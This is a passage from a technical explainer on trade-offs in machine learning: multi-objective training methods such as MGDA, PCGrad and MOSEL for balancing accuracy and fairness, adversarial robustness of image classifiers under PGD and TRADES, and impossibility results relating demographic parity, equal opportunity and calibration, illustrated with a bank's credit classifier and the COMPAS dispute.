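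With three tasks and a shared layer of width one, the achievable results lie on four curved surfaces. A balanced model can lie in a valley where the surfaces meet, and a weighted sum then misses it for the same reason it missed model R in the previous section. Hu and colleagues show that, for a shared layer of this width, a weighted sum reaches the whole front exactly when the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can be reversed so that no two are negatively correlated. With three tasks, this is impossible whenever the product of the three correlations is negative. With two tasks, it is always possible because reversing one sign is enough, so the theorem gives no reason to distrust a weighted sum of two losses.

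Hu and colleagues tested this on three outputs that violate the condition, taken from SARCOS, a data set of robot movements. They trained 100,000 models on weighted sums with random weights. The results clustered near the corners of the front, where one task does well, and partly along its edges. MGDA and a faster variant each converged to a balanced model in the middle, but each method gives only one model, and the developer can't choose which. Hu and colleagues also prove that choosing at random between networks, like the bank's coin toss, lets a weighted sum reach every point on the resulting front.

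The two results are compatible because the CelebA network could fit all its tasks, while the SARCOS network had a shared layer of width one for three tasks. Hu and colleagues expect similar surfaces in nonlinear networks but have not proved this. They also argue that Xin and colleagues' theory, whose conclusion fails for non-convex problems, doesn't explain that team's own experiments on neural networks. Hu and colleagues call for a new theory of why weighted sums work so well in practice.

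Newer comparisons examine when the choice of method matters. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, began with a network that labelled street scenes with seven classes and estimated depth. Equal weights did about as well as Impartial Multi-Task Learning, whose gradient component takes a step at the same angle to every task's gradient. Using a smaller shared network made little difference. When they added a third task and then raised the number of classes to 19, the specialised method did clearly better. The cosine between each task's gradient and the average gradient correctly ranked their problems by how much the specialised methods gained. Even so, they found that fixed weights other than equal ones could be competitive, though finding those weights by grid search becomes impractical with many tasks.

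*Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points to a different cause. In its image experiments, the imbalance between tasks correlated strongly with the lengths of the gradients but not with the angle between them. Scaling each loss according to its gradient's length matched a compute-heavy grid search over weights, while the specialised methods performed inconsistently across data sets. *AutoScale* (2025) lists conflict as one of five training problems, along with instability and unequal gradient lengths, loss sizes and learning speeds. In the 2026 comparison by Celik and colleagues, a model trained with equal weights classified two CelebA attributes, goatee and moustache, with 96.3% accuracy each. MGDA reached 96.7% and 96.1%, and PCGrad 95.4% and 96.1%. For tasks like these, it is sensible to first try tuning the weights or matching the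 gradient lengths.

### Why fairness and accuracy may be different

Nearly all this evidence concerns tasks that conflict weakly, but fairness and accuracy must conflict at any real compromise between them. Suppose the bank's classifier is Pareto stationary and neither gradient is zero. Then r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ = 0 with both weights positive, so the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and removing all conflict would mean leaving the Pareto front.

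*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this in agents trained on several rewards, where conflict became much more common once the agent reached the Pareto front. When a network can fit all its tasks at once, the gradients can instead all shrink to zero, as nearly happened on CelebA.

MGDA and two-loss PCGrad both stop when the gradients are exactly opposed, wherever on the front that happens. The compromise therefore depends on the network's starting weights and the path training takes. If the bank starts from a network already trained for accuracy alone, g₁ is almost zero, so MGDA's shortest average is almost zero too, and training hardly changes the network, however unfair it is. Training on a weighted sum of the losses would keep moving the network along the front towards the compromise set by the loss weights.

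So a finding that PCGrad doesn't improve average accuracy over 40 facial attributes is weak evidence about whether it helps with fairness. MGDA's balanced model on SARCOS also doesn't show that MGDA would give a bank the balance it wants. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) says researchers have done only limited work on gradient-based methods for this trade-off. The bank has more use for a method that lets it compare several compromises and choose one.

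### Preferences as inputs

The bank can train one model that takes the weights as an input, instead of training 25 classifiers, each with different weights. This input is the preference vector r, such as 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for fairness. After training, the bank can change the classifier by changing r, without retraining.

A Pareto hypernetwork does this with a second network, which takes r as input and outputs all the weights of the first. For large models, this second network becomes very large. If its last hidden layer has 100 units and the classifier has 7,000 weights, connecting that layer to the outputs takes 700,000 weights. In *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data*, Yao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) use a hypernetwork that takes a small set of past observations from a new optimisation problem and generates a model for that problem in one pass.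 That model maps any preference to a proposed solution. They tested this on optimisation problems with fixed data, not on training classifiers.

COSMOS is cheaper because it feeds r into the main network along with the data. With L as the list of losses, it minimises

r·L − λ cos(r, L).

The first term is a weighted sum of the losses. The second rewards a list of losses that points in the same direction as r, so that different preferences produce different models. The two terms can conflict, because a large weight on accuracy favours a low accuracy loss in the first term but an accuracy loss that is large relative to the others in the second. Suppose r = (1, 0), the losses are 0.3 and 0.4, and λ = 1. Differentiating the formula gives effective weights of −0.28 on accuracy and 0.96 on fairness, so training would raise the accuracy loss even though the preference is for accuracy alone. Celik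 and colleagues prove that COSMOS can settle at models that are not Pareto stationary when a preference is concentrated on one loss and λ is too large. In this example, both weights are positive when λ is 0.1, the value they used for COSMOS on face photographs.

### MOSEL

Celik and colleagues' own method, MOSEL (Multi-Objective Stackelberg Efficient Learning), splits the network in two. The first part turns the input into a set of activations, and the second part combines these with r to produce the output. For tables of records, r is simply two extra inputs to the second part. For images, a small added layer uses r to rescale and shift the activations. Each training step has four stages:

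1. Draw one preference r from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to one.
2. Run a batch of examples through both parts of the network.
3. Combine the losses with r as the weights, using either a weighted sum or the smooth worst case.
4. Compute one gradient and update both parts, with a learning rate usually ten times higher for the first part.

The name comes from a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The second part of the network is the leader. The first part is the follower, and its higher learning rate keeps it close to its best response. But both parts minimise the same loss, so in practice the method is ordinary training with random preferences and two learning rates. On census records, results barely changed when the ratio between the rates varied from 2 to 20.

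The stationarity theorem has a short proof. At a solution for preference r, the gradient of the combined loss is zero with respect to the weights in both parts. The combined loss rises whenever any single loss rises, so its gradient is a sum of the separate gradients with positive coefficients. Dividing this sum by the total of the coefficients gives a weighted average of the gradients that equals zero, so the model is Pareto stationary.

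The theorem assumes that the shared weights solve the problem for every preference. Training draws one preference per batch, so it pushes the average gradient over preferences towards zero. That average can be zero even when the gradients for individual preferences are not. The theorem therefore describes an ideal solution and does not guarantee that the trained model solves the problem at each value of r.

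Celik and colleagues tested MOSEL and COSMOS at 25 evenly spaced preferences on four fairness data sets: census records, criminal defendants (COMPAS), credit records and face photographs (FairFace). They scored each set of models by relative hypervolume, the share of the area between an ideal point and a bad reference point that the models dominate. The axes were classification error and the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between groups in how often truly qualified people receive a positive decision. For comparison, they also tested an ordinary classifier with a separate decision threshold for each group. The table shows test results averaged over five runs.

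| Data | MOSEL, weighted sum | MOSEL, smooth worst case | COSMOS | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.618 |
| Defendants | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.567 | 0.645 |
| Credit | 0.922 | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| Faces | 0.701 | 0.734 | 0.176 | 0.708 |

MOSEL did much better than COSMOS on faces and about as well elsewhere. Separate thresholds, a much simpler method, did best on defendants and tied with MOSEL on credit, but they require the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. On census records, MOSEL's most accurate setting had an error of 14.3% and a gap of 10.6 percentage points, and its fairest had an error of 21.1% and a gap of 0.9 points.

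On tasks with weak conflict, Celik and colleagues report small gains over separate networks. On images of two overlapping handwritten digits, MOSEL's accuracy was 91.9% for one digit and 90.1% for the other, compared with 91.3% and 89.5% for equal weighting. Selection may explain part of that lead, because they used the test results to pick the best-balanced of MOSEL's 25 models, while equal weighting produced only one. The time savings are clearer. Training MOSEL on two CelebA attributes took about as long as ordinary training, while MGDA took three times as long and five PCGrad runs took nearly ten times as long.

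They also argue that drawing random preferences makes the network favour features (properties of the input that it represents internally) that are useful for all its objectives. Under their assumptions, each step early in training multiplies a feature's strength by its usefulness for the current mix of losses. Suppose one feature is equally useful for both tasks, so its factor is 1 at every step. A second feature is useful only for the first task, and its factor is twice that task's weight. With fixed weights of one half, this factor is also 1. If the first task's weight is 0.9 at one step and 0.1 at the next, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2, so after two steps the second feature has 0.36 of its original strength.

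The effect depends on the Dirichlet parameter α, with smaller values producing more extreme preferences. By Celik and colleagues' formula, at α = 0.5 a shared feature overtakes a task-specific one that is up to twice as useful on average. At α = 1, it overtakes one that is up to about 1.36 times as useful.

The proof covers early training in simplified networks where both tasks rely on the same set of perpendicular features. Celik and colleagues say this assumption does not hold in general for fairness. Their experiments measured losses and errors, not features. On two image data sets where the objectives conflicted weakly, the hypervolume hardly changed with α. The claim is plausible for related tasks, but it still needs to be tested directly inside a trained network.

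### Auditing a model with many settings

With MOSEL, unlike an ordinary classifier, one set of weights gives a different classifier for every preference r, so an auditor has to approve a specific r as well as the weights. The auditor must also check that the bank uses the approved r for every applicant. If the bank used one value for men and another for women, approval rates for the two groups could differ even if each value had passed its own test.

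Next, the auditor should check that changing r has the intended effect. On the defendants' records, with a weighted sum and α = 0.5, moving from the most accurate model to the fairest reduced the average gap from 0.334 to 0.007. At α = 1.2, the gap fell only from 0.335 to 0.324, so changing r had almost no effect. Some settings also give models that are worse than those from another setting of the same network. On average, only about 15 of MOSEL's 25 models for credit records and 11 for faces were undominated on test data.

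If the bank may change r later, testing a few values is enough only if the results don't change unexpectedly between them. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove a limit on such changes for decision problems small enough to list every state in a table. With the smooth worst case and mild conditions on the preferences, each preference has exactly one optimal set of returns, and these returns change by at most a constant K times the change in the preference. With 25 evenly spaced values of the accuracy weight, every untested value is within 0.021 of a tested one. If K were 2 for that weight, the returns at an untested value would differ by at most 0.042 from those at the nearest tested value.

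Kubo and colleagues' theorem concerns exact optimal solutions, so it gives no value of K for a trained neural network. Approval rates can also jump when many applicants are close to the threshold, even if the losses change smoothly. The number of preferences to test grows quickly with the number of objectives: in steps of 0.1, there are 11 for two objectives and 286 for the loan classifier's four.

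Choosing the best setting after testing many introduces another error, because the smallest of 25 measured gaps is probably small partly by luck. The auditor should measure the chosen setting's gap again on applicants whose data wasn't used to choose it.

Examining the network's internals requires the same care. In MOSEL, the preference r enters only at the second part, so the first part's activations are the same for every r, and examining them once is enough. An examination of the second part covers only the preference used. In COSMOS, r enters with the data, so even the earliest activations can change with r.

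## Accuracy and robustness to attack

Rivas and Frank's census network lost less than a percentage point of balanced accuracy when they trained it on attacked records. Image classifiers usually lose more, and researchers disagree about whether this larger loss is unavoidable.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network answer wrongly. To make "slightly" precise, researchers fix a set of allowed changes in advance, usually

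Δ = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

Here δ lists the change to each number in the input, and ε limits the size of δ. Under the ℓ∞ norm, that size is the largest single change. The standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, sets ε at 8/255, so an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size is the ordinary length of δ, so the attacker can make a few larger changes or many tiny ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, note that the right set of allowed changes depends on the application.

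Tiny changes to an image's pixel values are dangerous because their effects add up. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier gives each number a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who shifts every number by 8/255 in the harmful direction changes the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

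min over the network's weights of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where f is the network, x an input and y its correct label. Nobody has a practical formula for the inner maximum, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes gradient steps on the input instead of the weights. With the attack settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, one training step on CIFAR-10 goes like this:

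1. Take a batch of images and add a small random change to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut any total change larger than 8/255 back to 8/255.
4. Repeat stages 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Compute the loss on the attacked images and take one ordinary descent step on the weights.

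Stage 2 uses only the sign of each gradient component because, under an ℓ∞ limit, the loss rises most, to first order, when every value moves as far as the limit allows. With the attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### TRADES

Plain adversarial training has no separate term for accuracy on unchanged inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived a loss that does, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from the robust error, the share of inputs for which some allowed change (or no change at all) produces a wrong answer. If the network gets the unchanged input wrong, the input counts towards the natural error. If the network gets it right but an allowed change makes the answer wrong, the input counts towards the boundary error, because it lies within ε of the decision boundary. No input counts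 towards both, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two terms conflict. The inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between positive and negative in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has a natural error of zero but a boundary error of 100%, because an attack can always move an input into a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is half that of the first classifier.

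Both errors count yes-or-no events, so TRADES, the method Zhang and colleagues built on this split, replaces them with a smooth loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in Δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The term after β compares the network's output on the attacked input with its output on the unchanged one, without using the correct label. Lowering this term pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the term counts relative to ordinary accuracy. The algorithm adds a little random noise to x before starting the training attack, because at x itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient of their difference is zero.

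They trained a fairly small network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced ordinary accuracy by about 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by another 6 points and reduced ordinary accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, an easier problem, ordinary accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of β.

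With a larger network and β = 1, TRADES reached 88.6% accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy. An earlier network with the same architecture but plain adversarial training reached 87.3% and 47.0%, so TRADES did better on both measures. At least some of the accuracy loss from plain adversarial training is therefore avoidable.

### A case where the conflict is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no training method can avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

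Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move their average to −0.03y, and a classifier that uses only that average is then right about 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1.

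Tsipras and colleagues prove that this affects every classifier. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's error on unchanged inputs is at most e, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

e · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19e. A classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature.

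The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature points to +1 while the weak features point to −1. Without an attack, these make up 5 of every 100 negative cases, the ones where the strong feature is wrong. Under attack, 95 of every 100 positive cases look exactly like them. A classifier that may be wrong on only 1 in 100 cases of each class can answer +1 on at most a fifth of these inputs, so under attack it gets at most a fifth of the 95 positive cases right, which is 19. Making its errors on other inputs would improve its accuracy under attack by less. More data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the distribution.

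### Do real images work this way?

In this construction, a small change can make an input look as if it belongs to the other class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the classes in real data sets are that close together by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.21, nearly seven times the attack limit of 0.031. The closest classes were in a set of house-number photographs, where the smallest distance was three times the limit after they excluded three duplicate or noisy images.

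If classes are this far apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust by giving each image the label of the class with the nearest member. An unchanged image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 0.21 from every other. After an attack, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least about 0.18 from the others, so its label stays the same.

Building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of every class, but a training set contains only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from the data. Its example is a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm learns to classify unchanged inputs perfectly.

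Distances between images in a data set also don't show where one class ends. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, so people would score about 90% on the same test. For those images the conflict is real, because a classifier that agrees with people is marked wrong.

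Limited data explains another part of the trade-off. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show that extra training examples can make a model worse even if every label is correct. Following their simplest example, suppose the right answer is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which reveals only θ₃. A learner that picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data estimates θ₁ and θ₂ as zero, so it is wrong only about θ₁. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is 1, changes both estimates to 0.5, so both are wrong. If x₂² averages 10 and x₁² averages 1, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. With enough varied examples, the learner would find all three coefficients and the error would disappear.

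Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy less on CIFAR-10 as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found the opposite on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved accuracy with few examples and reduced it with many. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theory by Min and colleagues that is consistent with both results. In this theory, under weak attacks, the accuracy lost to adversarial training first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. The loss persists only if the attack is strong enough to change the true answer.

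Raghunathan and colleagues then tested robust self-training, which uses extra images without labels. An ordinary network labels the extra images, and a new network trains adversarially on all of them. For linear regression with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that this removes the trade-off entirely. They also tried it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images:

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
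|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Plain adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Plain adversarial, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training improved both metrics for both methods. Some of the accuracy gain comes from having more images, since an ordinary network that used them reached 96.4%. The robust networks were still 4.6 and 6.7 points less accurate than that network.

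The effect of robust training on accuracy also depends on which changes the attacker may make. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the images, robust training raised accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that some of the attacks used in training reduce accuracy while adding almost no robustness. They picked out the CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but that an attacker could make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual change to the image. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected the network's final robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved its accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

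Most of the trade-off on photographs therefore looks avoidable, but nobody has avoided it yet. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes it as hard to handle.

### Current figures and the cost of scale

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The robust models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them all with the same set of attacks. The table shows the most robust model on each benchmark. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy across all the robust models whose exact architecture has a published accuracy under ordinary training.

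| Benchmark | Attack limit | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so better ones may exist. Bunzel also reports accuracy losses for models without an exact match by comparing them with a related architecture, but these figures are less reliable. For the top CIFAR-100 model, Bunzel reports a loss of 20.2 points, but this is measured against the related network's 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset.

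Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had earlier risen from 44% to 71% in six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, which observes that the best models are often very large ones from industrial labs. To find out how far scale can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss with the formula

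A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and both B and E fall as the synthetic images become more realistic. When the images are good, the fit recommends increasing N and D at roughly the same rate. Their best network used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached a robust accuracy of 74%, three points above the previous record.

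The same formula predicts that robust accuracy in classifying tiny photographs will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance through scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. These estimates extrapolate from the methods of 2024, and a more efficient algorithm could change them.

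In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of disturbances, including masks, image corruptions and changes of style. Across 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in training data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. None of these attacks uses the network's gradients to find the worst change, so the results aren't comparable with the robust accuracies above.

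### When the attack fails but the network isn't robust

Robust accuracy is a network's accuracy under the worst allowed change to each input. An attack may miss that change, so accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy unless a proof rules out any other successful change.

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning it uses the network's internals, in this case to compute gradients. If the loss is flat or jagged around an input, the gradient doesn't point towards harmful changes, so PGD can miss them. This is called gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences that relied on gradient masking, and later attacks cut their robust accuracy to between 0% and 15%.

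TRADES can produce the same fault. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-100 many times with β = 3, changing only the random seed. They measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD after each pass through the data and kept the version that scored highest. They then tested that version with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. One of the four, Square Attack, is a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs and searches by trial and error. The table compares two runs.

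| Test | Typical run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Robust accuracy, ten-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Robust accuracy, Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy and PGD would choose the unstable run, though it is about half as robust. The Square Attack result reveals the problem, because an attack that uses only the model's outputs should do worse than PGD, which also uses the gradients, unless the gradients are misleading.

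Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its robust accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. All 10 runs were unstable at β = 1, 7 of 10 at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. It was rare on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at the higher values of β, so it gives little reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 results that Zhang and colleagues obtained with β = 6.

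The likely cause is the second term of the TRADES loss. Training can lower this term by making the outputs stable, or by shaping the loss so that the training attack no longer finds harmful changes. In the unstable run that Li and colleagues followed closely, the network sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than unchanged ones, which should not happen if the attack works.

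To detect the fault during training, they used a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC:

FOSC = max over δ in Δ of (x + δ − x′) · ∇L(x′),

where x′ is the attacked input that PGD ends with. FOSC estimates how much further the attacker could raise the loss by moving from x′ to another allowed input. A value near zero means that PGD has converged, and a high value means that it stopped too early. In the unstable run, FOSC jumped while the PGD accuracy barely moved.

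Their repair adds random noise to the images in the next ten batches whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold, and never keeps a version of the network with a high FOSC value. On the seeds that had gone wrong, the repair raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, almost the same as in typical runs.

Test suites therefore combine attacks that fail for different reasons. Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, which is why AutoAttack's figure in the table is lower than Square Attack's. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, but developers could tune a defence to those four attacks. It therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, each designed against a particular defence, especially when AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness.

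*Auto-ART* (2026), an automated test suite, checks for masking before it runs its main attacks. Its warning thresholds are a FOSC value of 0.1 and a difference of 0.15 (15 points) between white-box and black-box results. The unstable run in the table has a difference of 16.5 points, so it would only just trigger the second warning. A run with a difference of 10 points would not trigger it, although Li and colleagues would call that run unstable. The FOSC check might still catch it. The suite then attacks each model with changes of several sizes under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, because a network that resists one kind of change may still fail under another.

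## Accuracy and fairness to groups

A robust classifier gives the same answer when its input changes slightly, but it can still approve one group far more often than another. How much accuracy it loses when that gap is closed depends partly on the definition of fairness, because the common definitions compare different rates.

### Three definitions on one table

Suppose a bank offers a credit card to people it predicts earn more than $50,000 a year, and that 30% of men and 11% of women earn that much, close to the shares in the census records that Rivas and Frank used. The classifier gives each person a score of either 55% or 5%, which is its estimate of the probability that they are a high earner. The bank offers the card to everyone with a score of 55%.

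| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High earners | 300 | 110 |
| Score of 55%, offered the card | 500, including 275 high earners | 120, including 66 high earners |
| Score of 5%, refused | 500, including 25 high earners | 880, including 44 high earners |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions. The bank offers the card to 50% of men and 12% of women, so the parity gap is 38 percentage points.

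Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires that people who truly qualify receive positive decisions at the same rate in every group. The bank offers the card to 92% of high-earning men (275 of 300) and 60% of high-earning women (66 of 110), a gap of 32 points.

Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. Among people with a score of 55%, 55% of the men and 55% of the women are high earners, and among people with a score of 5%, 5% of the men and 5% of the women are. The classifier is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though it fails the other two tests by a wide margin.

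### The cost of exact parity

A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly qualify. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that under exact demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. The bank's groups have base rates of 30% and 11%, so under exact parity their error rates add up to at least 19 percentage points.

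A perfect classifier would offer the card to each group at exactly its base rate, and each wrong decision changes the number of offers by one. A group's offer rate can therefore differ from its base rate by at most its error rate. If both groups have the same offer rate q, their error rates are at least |30 − q| and |11 − q| points, which add up to at least 19 for any q. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 9.5% or more. If the bank tolerates a parity gap of g points, the minimum sum of the two error rates falls to 19 − g points.

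The overall error can be much lower, because the theorem gives both groups equal weight whatever their size. If women were 10% of customers, the bank could make perfect decisions about men and offer the card to 30% of women. It would then be wrong about 19% of women, who make up only 1.9% of all customers.

The classifier in the table misclassifies 25% of men and 9.8% of women. These error rates already add up to more than 19 points, but parity would still lower its accuracy. If the scores are the true probabilities, the way to reach parity that adds the fewest errors is to withdraw the offer from 380 of the 500 men with a score of 55%, chosen at random. Each withdrawal replaces a 45% chance of error with a 55% chance, so the expected number of errors rises by 38, from 348 to 386. Offering the card to 380 more women instead, all with scores of 5%, would add 342 errors on average.

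The bank would then offer the card to 12% of each group, but it would reach 22% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women. The equal opportunity gap would go from 32 points in favour of men to 38 points in favour of women.

A classifier can satisfy equal opportunity without this kind of loss, even when base rates are unequal. A perfect classifier offers the card to every high earner in both groups, so its equal opportunity gap is zero.

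### Definitions that rule each other out

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) combines calibration with two other conditions. The average score of people who truly qualify should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who don't. The bank's classifier fails the first of these two conditions, because its average score for high earners is 51% among men and 35% among women.

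They prove that all three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. To see why, let x be the average score of people who qualify and y the average score of people who don't, the same in both groups. In a calibrated group with base rate p, the average score equals p, so

px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p).

The left side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

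Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. For any group with base rate p,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people who get a positive decision. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people who get a negative decision. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive decisions that are correct. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their FPRs must differ.

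This explains a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the formula would give black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of white defendants.

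A developer can still try to equalise any two of the three rates and accept a difference in the third. COMPAS could have had equal error rates, but a high-risk rating would then have been wrong more often for white defendants. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity is hard to justify for predicting reoffending but well suited to hiring or admissions, where the law may require it. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately recommend no definition.

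### When fairness costs no accuracy

All these results treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If the records are biased against a group, a fairness requirement can make a classifier more accurate.

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study records that omit some qualified members of a disadvantaged group or wrongly label them as unqualified. Suppose the best possible rule would approve 900 people in that group, of whom 600 would repay a loan and 300 would not. If the bank's records include only 200 of the 600 who would repay but all 300 who would not, a classifier trained for accuracy on those records refuses all 900. Refusing them produces fewer errors than approving them on the records (200 instead of 300), but more in reality (600 instead of 300).

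An equal opportunity constraint can correct this. The missing people are a random sample of those who would repay, so their absence doesn't change the share of such people that a rule approves. The best rule therefore still satisfies the constraint on the biased data. Refusing everyone in the disadvantaged group would satisfy it only if the bank also refused everyone in the other group who would repay, which would cause many more errors.

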